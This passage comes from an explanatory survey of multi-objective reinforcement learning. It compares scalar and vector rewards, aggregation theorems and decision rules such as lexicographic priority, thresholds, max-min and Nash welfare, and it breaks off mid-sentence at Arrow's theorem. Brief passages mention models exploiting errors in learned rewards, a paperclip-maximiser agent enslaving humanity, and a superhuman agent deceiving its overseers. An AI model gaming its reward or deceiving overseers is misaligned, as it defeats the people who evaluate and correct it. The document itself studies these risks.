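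The second property follows from the first, and ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has both under the same assumptions, so any advantage of RACO has to be shown by experiment. Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using pairs of example summaries in which the better one was longer 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods they tested on Llama 3.1 improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO does not solve the unit problem, because the user's weights still apply to losses fitted to comparisons.

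### A missed trade-off or a wrong reward

All these methods try to better balance the scores they receive. A developer can detect a poor balance from the scores themselves, for example when summary coverage falls to 0.054, and then change the weights, the normalisation or the training method. But the model can also find answers that the learned rewards score too highly. Every score then looks good, so detecting the failure requires new human ratings or an independent judge.

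In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, then had a separate language model judge the answers. With raw rewards, the judged quality fell as training moved the models further from their starting point. The log-probability score did better at every distance. One reason is that it rises little when an already good answer improves. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ training on raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the log-probability score raises it by only about 1%. A learned reward probably cannot distinguish such answers reliably, so the smaller change is safer.

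Better optimisation does not correct an inaccurate reward and may exploit its errors faster. If a safety model wrongly gives good answers low scores, SA-MRPO will treat those scores as room for improvement and put more weight on safety. ORPG's gains in usefulness and harmlessness are also hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues apparently used the same two learned reward models for training and evaluation. The gains show that ORPG is good at raising those models' scores, but not that people would prefer its answers. The mathematics results are more reliable in this respect, because the correctness reward checks each final answer against a known solution.

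## When one scalar reward can replace several objectives

An agent trained on a weighted sum of objectives receives one number per step, however many objectives the sum includes. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and all its abilities, from perception to language, can arise in an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent that earned 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

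"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as part of its evidence. AlphaZero is a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, and AlphaZero learned them all together. But Go has one clear objective, so AlphaZero's success is only weak evidence that a single reward is enough for tasks with several objectives.

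This hypothesis is about which abilities emerge when an agent pursues a goal defined by a scalar reward, whereas the older "reward hypothesis" says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some such reward. Teaching slides from McGill University present the 2021 paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single formulation of the whole problem. Silver and colleagues distinguish the two hypotheses in a footnote, but most of the dispute is about their claims that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities, and that multi-objective learning is a special case.

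### Objections from multi-objective researchers

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward can produce knowledge, imitation and basic communication. Their objections concern trade-offs, priorities, changing goals and safety.

On trade-offs, they point out that an agent maximising a weighted sum will never choose a policy in a dent of the Pareto front, such as the delivery robot's route B, even if that policy suits the user best. However, Lu and colleagues proved that the dents disappear when the robot may randomise. A scalar reward also need not be a weighted sum of the existing objectives. An engineer could give the robot a reward of 1 for taking route B, although this requires knowing in advance that B is the right choice. A missed route also doesn't count against the hypothesis about intelligence, which requires only that some reward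 produces the abilities.

Strict priorities are harder to express. Suppose the robot's owner will not accept any extra risk of a collision in exchange for speed. A fast delivery is worth 10, a slow and perfectly safe one is worth 9, and a collision costs 990. If driving fast causes a collision with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected return is

$$10(1-\varepsilon) - 990\,\varepsilon = 10 - 1000\,\varepsilon$$

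The expected reward for driving fast exceeds the 9 for driving slowly whenever the risk is below one in a thousand, so the robot drives fast. A larger penalty lowers that limit but never removes it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that such preferences require a reward with two components, but they concede that a scalar may suffice in a known, fixed environment. For example, if driving fast always carries a 1% risk, any penalty above 90 makes driving slowly better. But with a penalty of 100, the robot would drive fast if it moved to a town where the risk was 0.1%.

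According to the argument about changing goals, an agent with separate rewards for speed and care can learn about both while pursuing one, and switch as soon as its user's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only ever received a total cannot. However, Silver and colleagues restrict only the reward to one number. They allow the agent's observations to include separate measurements of speed and care, and expect a good agent to use such signals. The disagreement is then about whether engineers should use a reward vector to tell the agent which measurements may matter later, or leave a scalar-reward agent to discover that for itself. Teoh and colleagues' comparison on Hopper does not settle this, because an evaluator chose among the multi-objective policies after seeing their results.

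Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also rejects scalar reward but does not accept this argument, because the state can include the animal's condition, so a single reward could be 2 for food when the animal is hungry and 0.5 when it is full. Vamplew and colleagues describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness, which suggests that a single objective can produce creatures with many drives. They answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop such drives, whereas engineers can build them in from the start.

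Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument compares the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. With separate objectives, people can inspect the trade-offs, select another policy when an outcome is bad, and have the agent defer to them when it meets a trade-off unlike any in its training. This fails as an objection to the hypothesis, since a dangerous agent can still be intelligent. It is better as advice to designers, although a reward vector can omit something important as easily as a single reward can. They acknowledge that a superhuman agent might still deceive its overseers.

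Vamplew and colleagues also argue that single-objective learning is a special case of multi-objective learning, not the other way round, because a scalar is a vector with one component. In their later utility-based framework, they recover the ordinary single-objective problem by using one objective and a utility function that leaves the return unchanged. Each kind of learning could be a special case of the other if every multi-objective problem had an equivalent scalar one, but most do not.

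### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider any rule that ranks all policies, including randomised ones, by their value vectors. They ask when a single reward $R$ produces the same ranking with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor. They prove that if any reward does so, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

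$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

The weights may be negative.

The delivery robot provides a small case. Suppose its owner ranks policies by their lower average score:

| Policy | Value vector | Lower score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | $10w_1$ |
| Always C | (0, 10) | 0 | $10w_2$ |
| A or C by fair coin | (5, 5) | 5 | $5w_1+5w_2$ |

The rule ranks A and C equally, so a weighted sum can reproduce it only if $w_1 = w_2$. With those weights, the coin flip scores $10w_1$, the same as A. But the rule ranks the coin flip above A, so no weighted sum can reproduce the rule.

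In this case we can also rule out every other scalar reward directly. Whatever the reward, the coin flip's expected return is halfway between those of A and C, so if A and C tie, the coin flip ties with them. The argument depends on ranking randomised policies. If the robot had to keep to one route, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A and C would reproduce the worst-case ranking.

Like the convexity result, the general proof relies on every return being linear in the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same value vector, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same return under $R$. Skalse and Abate start from a policy whose frequencies can shift slightly in every direction the environment allows. Any shift that leaves all the objectives unchanged must also leave the return under $R$ unchanged. Because that return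 is linear in the frequencies, it must be a weighted sum of the objectives.

Except in trivial cases, therefore, no single reward can reproduce a strict priority order, a count of how many minimum requirements a policy meets, or a rule that maximises one objective subject to a minimum on another. For example, the worst-case rule reduces to one reward if the same objective has the lowest value under every policy.

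### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about how a group should rank risky options when its members disagree. As Skalse and Abate present it, the theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and has three premises:

1. A utility function describes each member's preferences, and the member ranks lotteries (options with random outcomes) by expected utility.
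2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, which also depend on the scale of each member's utility.

If we treat the group's members as objectives and the outcomes as complete runs, the group's utility corresponds to the single reward. The second premise by itself rules out the worst-case rule, because the expected utility of a fair coin flip is always the average of its two outcomes' utilities.

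Harsanyi's proof does not carry over directly, because there may be infinitely many possible runs and policies can produce only some of the distributions over them. Suppose a robot has four fixed routes, worth (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10) to a group's two members, and the group's utility is 1 for the last route and 0 for the others. If the robot cannot randomise, the third premise holds trivially, because no two routes leave both members indifferent. But no weighted sum of the members' utilities equals the group's utility, even with an added constant. The first three routes all have group utility 0, which forces both weights to be zero, so the fourth would have utility 0 as well.

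The problem appears when a coin flip chooses the route. A flip between the first and last routes averages (5, 5), and so does a flip between the middle two, so both members are indifferent between the two flips. But the group's expected utility is 0.5 for the first flip and 0 for the second. Skalse and Abate therefore had to prove that the policies in a decision process vary enough to force a weighted sum, even though they cannot produce every lottery.

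### Making one policy the best

The theorem is about whole rankings, and making one chosen policy optimal is much easier. If the policy takes one fixed action in each state, an engineer can give a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. The chosen policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a lower return. A scalar reward can therefore make route B the best even though no weighted sum of speed and care with non-negative weights does.

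Skalse and Abate include this result in an appendix but regard this version of the question as trivial. In a complex task, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. The reward of 0 or −1 treats every wrong action alike, whether it causes a short delay or a crash. The engineer also has to know the right action in every state before training begins, which removes most of the reason for using reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues similarly note that a specially chosen reward can induce any behaviour, but intend their hypothesis to be much stronger than that.

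Even under this easier standard, a scalar reward cannot express some kinds of behaviour. It cannot make a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only optimal one. It also cannot express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is going left in some states and right in others.

### Rewards that depend on the past

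Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to the original states, but in Silver and colleagues' model the agent acts on its whole history. If the state includes the totals collected so far, a scalar reward can express any utility of single runs (ESR). Kim and colleagues' AETDICE uses such a reward, equal to the change in utility at each step. *Highly Incremental* (2026) applies the same idea to probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run.

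Without such a record, a scalar reward can fail to express even one objective. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable runs identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. An engineer therefore cannot make an agent risk-averse by finding a reward whose return is the logarithm of the original return. The exception is an environment where each state can be reached by only one path, so the state already contains the history. Silver and colleagues' remark that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities is thus correct if the reward can depend on history, but generally wrong otherwise.

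Even a reward that depends on the full history cannot express every ranking based on average returns (SER). Each run of the robot's coin-flip policy is identical to a run of A or a run of C, so any such reward gives the coin-flip policy the average of the returns of A and C. It therefore cannot express the worst-case rule.

Other goals depend on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the depot". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. They prove that each one has an equivalent scalar reward in any given environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the task's dependence on the environment is trivial. An engineer could penalise the robot for entering any street from which it cannot return, but a new one-way sign might change which streets those are.

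### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled all 289 ordered pairs. The table describes six of the methods:

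| Method | What ranks the policies | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | expected discounted return | reaching a goal eventually, however late |
| Long-run average reward | average reward per step | differences only at the start of a run |
| Temporal logic | probability that a run satisfies a formula | a strict ranking of three fixed routes |
| Utility of single runs (ESR) | average utility | a 50% chance of some outcome, with no credit for more |
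| Utility of average returns (SER) | utility of the value vector | some strict priority orders |
| Any ranking of value vectors | the ranking itself | differences in states that the policy never visits |

The temporal-logic method fails on three routes because a formula is either true or false of a run. If each route produces the same run every time, it can get only one of two scores, so at least two of the three routes must tie.

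Under ESR, several rewards are no more expressive than one reward followed by an arbitrary function of its return, which is awkward for advocates of reward vectors. Suppose there are at most eight possible transitions, each with its own whole-number reward from 1 to 8, and the discount factor is 0.1. The digits of the return then record every transition in order, so a function of the return can assign any utility to each run. This would be an impractical way to train an agent, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on allowing discontinuous functions.

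The SER method is strictly more expressive than ESR in this comparison, but it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and three actions, that is 1,200 rewards. The comparison also covers only policies without memory. Suppose one robot flips a coin to choose a route before each of two deliveries, while another flips once and remembers its choice for the second delivery. Their average returns are the same, but only the first robot can take both routes in a single run. A utility function applied to each run can therefore distinguish policies that have the same average returns.

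Subramani and colleagues did not measure how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Their results are therefore grounds for ruling out a method for a given goal, but not for recommending one.

### Which preferences fit a scalar reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which has four requirements. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must be transitive. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Continuity requires that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third,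 some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Discounted rewards also require that putting the same event before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the discount factor.

A utility function applied to the total rewards of a single run can break the requirement about time, because past rewards can change which future is better. Adding the running total of each objective's rewards to the state solves this problem.

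Strict priorities violate continuity. If avoiding collisions has strict priority over speed, no mixture of fast deliveries and collisions is as good as a slow delivery, because even the smallest chance of a collision makes the mixture worse. Shakerinava and colleagues extend a 1954 theorem by Hausner to show that a reward vector can represent such preferences if the agent compares its components in order of priority. If there are finitely many states and actions and each component has a discount factor below 1, some optimal policy still takes one fixed action in each state.

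The worst-case rule breaks independence, and a constraint can too. A and C tie under the worst-case rule, so independence requires them to stay tied when each is mixed equally with C. But mixing A with C gives the coin flip, which the rule ranks above C, while mixing C with itself gives C. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* identifies constraints, rather than the number of drives, as the real obstacle to scalar reward, using the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Similarly, the delivery robot's fastest policy with an average care score of at least 4 is a mixture of A and C. Any scalar reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes always taking A optimal, which violates the constraint because A's care score is 0.

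Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break these requirements are reasonable. For a single delivery, ranking the coin flip above both A and C looks inconsistent, because the robot will take one of the two. Over 100 deliveries it makes more sense, since the firm gets a mixture of fast and careful trips. But a scalar reward can then express nearly the same preference, if one run covers all 100 deliveries and the state includes the totals. If the utility is the lower of the two average scores, alternating between A and C scores 5, flipping a coin each time scores about 4.6 on average, and always taking A scores 0. This approach does not work for goals about probabilities, such as the 88% chance of success in Space Traders, because a single trip either succeeds or fails.

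*LEMUR* (2026) argues for vector rewards on the more practical grounds that a single reward fitted to human comparisons can conflate distinct criteria. Its method learns a separate reward model from each stream of feedback and trains a set of policies on the resulting vector. This argument would hold even if the user's preferences met every requirement for a scalar reward, because the engineers may not know the right weights when they collect the feedback.

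## Priorities, thresholds and worst-case rules, and who chooses among them

A user whose preferences do not fit a weighted sum needs another decision rule, meaning a rule that ranks policies once their performance on every objective is known. Suppose the delivery robot has four driving styles with these average scores:

| Style | Speed | Care | Average of the two | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
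| Sprint | 16 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 32 |
| Brisk | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Steady | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 42 |
| Crawl | 1 | 6.1 | 3.55 | 1 | 6.1 |

We assume for now that the robot must keep to one style. An owner who averages the scores picks Sprint, and one who multiplies them picks Brisk. An owner who looks only at the lower score picks Steady. One who puts care first, and uses speed only to break ties, picks Crawl. None of these styles lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, so each has the highest weighted average for some choice of weights. An algorithm that maximises a weighted average can therefore find any of them, and the owners differ only in what they prefer.

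### Strict priority

A lexicographic rule compares policies on the most important objective and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. Its characteristic fault is that it accepts a large loss on a lower objective for a tiny gain on a higher one. In the last two rows of the table, it prefers Crawl to Steady, giving up six of seven points of speed for a tenth of a point of care, and it would do the same for a thousandth. Measured averages almost never tie exactly, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice.

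In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents such preferences when both scores can take any value. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof. Suppose a function $u(\text{care}, \text{speed})$ represents them. For every care score $a$, $u(a,2)$ must exceed $u(a,1)$, so there is an interval between the two values. A higher care score beats a lower one at any speed, so the intervals for different care scores cannot overlap. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

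Vamplew and colleagues cite the impossibility in their case against scalar rewards, but it depends on a continuous range of scores. Dean also proves that any countable set of options has a numerical representation, and for the four driving styles the numbers 1 to 4 are enough. The previous section's obstacle to a single reward was different. It arose because a reward must also value a coin flip at the average of its outcomes' values.

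Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to follow strict priorities by filtering actions:

1. The agent estimates a separate Q-value for each objective.
2. In each state it keeps the actions whose first Q-value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
3. Among those, it keeps the actions whose second Q-value is within $\tau$ of the best remaining one, and so on down the list.

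They prove that the agent reaches a lexicographically optimal policy if it tries every action often enough and the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than every gap between two actions' true values. Those gaps are usually unknown in advance. With a larger tolerance, the agent can lose up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the first objective. For example, it can lose up to 1 point when $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

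A tolerance also softens the rule's fault, but it creates another. Suppose the owner treats care scores within 1 point of each other as tied. Brisk then beats Steady and Steady beats Crawl, both on speed, but Crawl beats Brisk because their care scores differ by 1.1, so the comparisons form a cycle. If the owner instead keeps every style within 1 point of the best care score, as the algorithm does with actions, the choice among all four is Steady. But if the robot loses the ability to crawl, the best care score falls to 6, Brisk comes within the tolerance, and the owner switches to Brisk, even though Crawl was never the choice.

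Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that earlier methods for continuous actions need tolerances tuned to the scale of the rewards. They build the priority into the training step. Among the directions that would not reduce any other objective in a small enough step, the update takes the one closest to the gradient of the least important objective. When the gradients for care and speed conflict, this removes the conflicting part of the speed gradient, as ORPG does, but does not add care's gradient. The update can then improve speed but leaves care unchanged, however often it is repeated. To improve care as well, the algorithm draws at random, at each step, how many of the top objectives to include. When it draws one, it follows care's gradient alone. Their tests used variants of a two-dimensional navigation task, so they provide little evidence about harder problems.

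### Thresholds and constraints

An owner who finds strict priority too extreme can require a care score of at least 5 and otherwise maximise speed. This rule picks Brisk. Skalse and Abate define the rule so that it also ranks policies below the threshold, with more care ranked higher.

The usual training method for constraints uses a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda$ on care that adjusts itself. The agent maximises speed plus $\lambda$ times care, and after each round the algorithm updates the price with a step size $\eta$:

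$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(5 - \text{care})\big)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the robot sprints. Its care score is 2, which is below the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 2, Brisk has the highest total, care reaches 5, and $\lambda$ stops rising. If the owner sets the limit at 5.5, $\lambda$ moves back and forth around 3 and the robot alternates between Brisk and Steady. If it uses each half the time, its average scores are (8.5, 5.5), which is acceptable only to an owner who judges the average. Skalse and colleagues use the same method for strict priorities, but replace the fixed limit with the best value that training has reached on the more important objective, minus a small tolerance. The owner therefore does not need to know how much care is attainable, and cannot mistakenly set a limit that this robot could never meet, such as 8.

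With a threshold, a small change in the limit or in a style's score can abruptly change the choice. Raising the limit from 5 to 5.01 switches the robot from Brisk to Steady and lowers its speed score by 3 points. With the limit at 5, a style scoring 100 for speed and 4.99 for care would lose to Brisk, while care above the limit brings no benefit. These abrupt changes also cause problems during learning. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply, and notes that some agents never reach the goal. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports that an agent with a safety threshold sometimes stops doing anything useful in situations where it is too likely to break the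 limit.

Some sets of constraints are also impossible to satisfy together, and an unordered list doesn't specify which to break. *TierCEM*, the planner in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), combines limits with a strict order of priority. It samples many candidate plans, keeps the best and samples again near them. When candidates violate limits, that order determines which violation to repair next and which more important limits the surviving candidates must still respect.

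### The worst objective

The max-min rule ranks policies only by their lowest score, so it picks Steady. It would also rank a policy worth (6.01, 6.01) above one worth (100, 6).

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to learn such a policy from weighted sums when the agent may randomise:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i\ V_i^{\pi} \;=\; \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

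The algorithm looks for the weights that make the best available score as low as possible, which in effect moves weight towards whichever objective is lagging. For the robot's old routes A and C, it finds equal weights and a score of 5. This is the correct max-min value, because flipping a coin between them yields (5, 5). But always taking A also scores 5 under equal weights, even though its worst objective is 0. Park and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for randomness, much as CAPQL does, which makes the agent mix the tied routes almost equally.

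Softer versions give the other objectives a little weight. Smith and colleagues discuss MORE, an earlier function that sums $-e^{-V_i}$ over the objectives, so that a low score reduces the total far more than a high one raises it. MORE selects Steady from the table, but how soft the rule is depends on the unit chosen for the scores. If the owner records all scores in units ten times larger, so that Steady becomes (0.7, 0.6), MORE selects Brisk, and with units a hundred times larger it selects Sprint.

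Their preferred function, SFELLA, scores a positive value as $\ln(V_i+1)$ and a negative one as $1-e^{-V_i}$. In small grid worlds it learned faster than a thresholded method on three of four tasks and performed equally well by the end. They argue that an engineer may not know the right threshold in advance, and that a gradual loss of priority often fits people's aims better than a sudden one. SFELLA picks Brisk, and for positive scores it closely resembles the product rule, because adding the logarithms ranks policies by the product of $V_i+1$.

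The generalised Gini function is another compromise. It sorts a policy's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With a weight of 0.6 on the lower score it picks Sprint, with 0.7 Brisk and with 0.8 Steady. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network for many such weightings, so a user can decide after training how much to favour the lowest-scoring objective. They argue that the fair policies always belong to the convex coverage set, so weighted sums would be able to find them. That holds only if policies can be randomised. If the robot must keep to one route, no weighted sum selects route B, at (4, 4), but a Gini function with 0.9 on the lower score does, because it gives B a score of 4 and A and C a score of 1 each.

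Siddique and colleagues require a fair rule to favour any small transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one. This makes sense when the objectives are people's returns in a common unit. If the objectives were speed and care, the owner would first have to say what it means to move a point from one to the other.

### The product of utilities

Nash welfare ranks policies by the product of their scores, or equivalently by the geometric mean. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it as a balance between total benefit and fairness. A zero on any objective makes the product zero, but otherwise the rule, unlike max-min, rewards improvements to the higher-scoring objective. Doubling every care score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the owner does not have to decide how many points of speed equal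 a point of care.

The rule does depend on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all four care scores changes the products to 192, 150, 112 and 16.1, so the choice moves from Brisk to Sprint. Negative scores make the product meaningless, since −2 and −3 multiply to 6. In bargaining theory, where the rule originated, zero stands for what each party gets if they fail to agree, but a robot's speed and care have no such natural zero.

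Fan and colleagues multiply the returns on the different objectives within each run, then average these products across runs. They prove that even approximating the best policy is then hard, using the example of an agent that hands out items one at a time and chooses a recipient for each. Maximising the product of the recipients' utilities is known to be hard even though nothing in the example is random, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below some fixed margin unless P = NP. Maximising the product of *average* returns is much easier, because an algorithm can compute the best randomised policy efficiently. Their own algorithm is a form of Q-learning that adds the rewards so far to the expected future rewards for each objective, then picks the action with the highest product of these totals. They prove that it converges, but their hardness result implies that it cannot always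 find a nearly optimal policy quickly unless P = NP.

### Units, zero points and coin flips

The table applies each rule to the four driving styles, first as measured, then with care counted in tenths of a point, and then with 10 added to every care score. The limit stays at 5 throughout. The last column shows whether the rule satisfies the independence axiom when the owner applies it to average returns.

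| Rule | As measured | Care in tenths | Care plus 10 | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Sprint | Steady | Sprint | yes |
| Care first, then speed | Crawl | Crawl | Crawl | yes |
| Care at least 5, then speed | Brisk | Sprint | Sprint | no |
| Lower score | Steady | Sprint | Sprint | no |
| Product | Brisk | Brisk | Sprint | no |

Only strict priority gives the same answer throughout. The max-min rule does worst, even though it is meant to protect the weakest objective. When care is measured in tenths, Sprint is worth (16, 20), so the rule picks the most reckless style. An owner who knows that the scale has changed can correct the weights or the limit. But a learned reward has an arbitrary unit and zero and may contain unknown shaping, so nobody knows what to correct.

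The max-min rule and constraints violate independence, as the previous section explained. So does the product, because it scores routes A and C at 0 but the coin flip between them higher. Critics consider this inconsistent and say it matters in practice. Once a flip has selected route A, max-min and the product both rank flipping again above taking A, so an owner who reapplied either rule after each flip would keep flipping.

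Others do not consider the violation a fault. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem, whose premises include independence. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a coin flip gives both a fair chance, unlike simply handing it to one of them. On this view there is no reason to flip again, because the loser has already had that chance. Fan and colleagues take the opposite view for their own rule, because a policy that gives everything to a random user is fair on average but unfair in every run. A rule that scores each run and averages the scores always satisfies independence, even if the score is a minimum or a product. The dispute is therefore about whether a fair chance has value in itself, and appealing to independence cannot settle it.

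### EvoIdeator's reward

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals, using a reward that the paper calls lexicographic. Another model applies nine checks to each proposal. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks and a sound method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. If a proposal passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the number it passes out of all nine.

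The paper explains that this keeps the secondary checks from diluting the signal once the primary ones are nearly complete. The formula and the explanation agree, and together they mean that passing a further primary check can lower the reward:

| Primary passes | Secondary passes | *EvoIdeator*'s reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
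| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

A perfect proposal receives a lower reward than one that fails two primary checks. The last column shows a simple alternative that does respect the priority, because four secondary passes can never outweigh one primary pass. A single number can represent strict priority here because there are finitely many possible scores.

The trained model's proposals are close to the point where the reward drops. After one round of revision, they passed on average about 3.2 primary checks and 2.6 secondary ones, according to a different judge from the one used in training. A proposal that passes three primary and three secondary checks earns 6, and fixing one more primary fault lowers the reward to 4. Training subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts, so the better proposal may end up with a negative score.

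*EvoIdeator* still beat the untrained model on all five primary checks after revision. The reward does rise with every check passed when a draft passes fewer than four primary checks, and the first drafts passed only about 1.5 of the five. The paper attributes the model's weak results on length to the priority for scientific rigour. But in that range the printed formula counts length as much as feasibility, so this explanation is doubtful unless the code differs from the formula.

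### Finding out what one user wants

An engineer who doesn't want to choose the rule can ask the user. Suppose the robot's owner answers two easy questions, saying that Brisk is better than Sprint and better than Steady. If the owner's utility is a weighted sum, preferring Brisk to Sprint means that the weight on care is at least two thirds, and preferring Brisk to Steady means that it is at most three quarters.

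These answers do not identify the rule, because they also fit the product of the scores and a care limit of 5. Suppose the engineers develop a fifth style worth (24, 1). Every weight in the range ranks it above Brisk, while the product and the limit both rank it below. If the owner also preferred Crawl to Steady, the weight on care would have to exceed 0.98, which is outside the range, so either the weighted sum or one of the answers would have to be wrong. Without such a contradiction, the engineers may never notice if the weighted sum is wrong.

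People's answers also depend on the form of the question. The 11 practitioners who struggled to set eight weights in Lunar Lander had to name numbers instead of choosing between outcomes. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that people favour the more important attribute more strongly when they choose between two options than when they name an amount that would make the options equally good. An owner might therefore choose Steady over Brisk, which implies that a point of care is worth at least 3 points of speed, and then say that it is worth 2. Neither answer is obviously the true one. Some people do not trade off at all. Yee and colleagues (2007) reported that about two thirds of their subjects judged smartphones by a lexicographic rule, although this may have been a shortcut that they would abandon if it meant giving up enough on other attributes.

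Simulated users avoid these problems, so they cannot be used to measure them. In *ParetoChat* (2026), a chat interface for finding a preferred trade-off, a language model plays the decision maker. It is instructed to explore the range of solutions and then concentrate on promising ones, and it can call a tool that returns an exact preference score for any solution. Such a simulation can show whether the interface helps someone search, but a real owner has no such tool.

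Hayes and colleagues recommend showing the user the finished policies, which removes the need to state a rule. This works well for four driving styles and two scores, but their examples also include a study of buying a military tank with some 17 objectives. Even if each objective had only a good and a bad level, there would be 131,072 combinations, so someone has to filter the list first, and that filter is a decision rule.

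Scores also don't show how a policy behaves, and an owner might accept a policy's scores but object to the behaviour that produced them. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) note in *TREX* that users typically choose a policy by its returns alone. *TREX* cuts recordings of a trained policy into short pieces, groups similar pieces and trains new policies with one group left out at a time. If leaving out a simulated robot's long leaps lowers its speed and saves energy, the leaps are part of how the policy trades energy for speed.

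When nobody can ask the user, the engineer can average over the utilities the user might have. For weighted sums, this is the same as using the average weights. Suppose the owner is equally likely to put a weight of 0.3 or 0.9 on care. The average is 0.6, which selects Sprint. But an owner whose weight is 0.9 would score Sprint at 3.4 and Steady at 6.1, so choosing by the average risks a large loss.

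Averaging different kinds of rule brings back the problem of units. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the owner cares about the average of the two scores and a 60% chance that only the lower score matters. Steady then has the highest expected utility, at 6.2. Doubling a utility function doesn't change how it ranks the styles, but if the engineer doubles the averaging function, Brisk wins with 9.0 to Steady's 8.8. Multiplying it by four makes Sprint the best. An owner with lexicographic priorities may not have a utility function to average.

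### Several people and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people share the robot. One ranks the styles by the average of their scores, another by the product and the third by the lower score. A majority prefers Brisk to each of the other styles, so majority voting selects Brisk. But suppose the third person is replaced by someone who dislikes compromises and ranks Steady first, Sprint second and Brisk last. Leaving Crawl aside, majorities of two to one now prefer Sprint to Brisk, Brisk to Steady, and Steady to Sprint, so the group has no best style.

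The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. His theorem concerns finitely many people, at least three options, and a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. It requires that:

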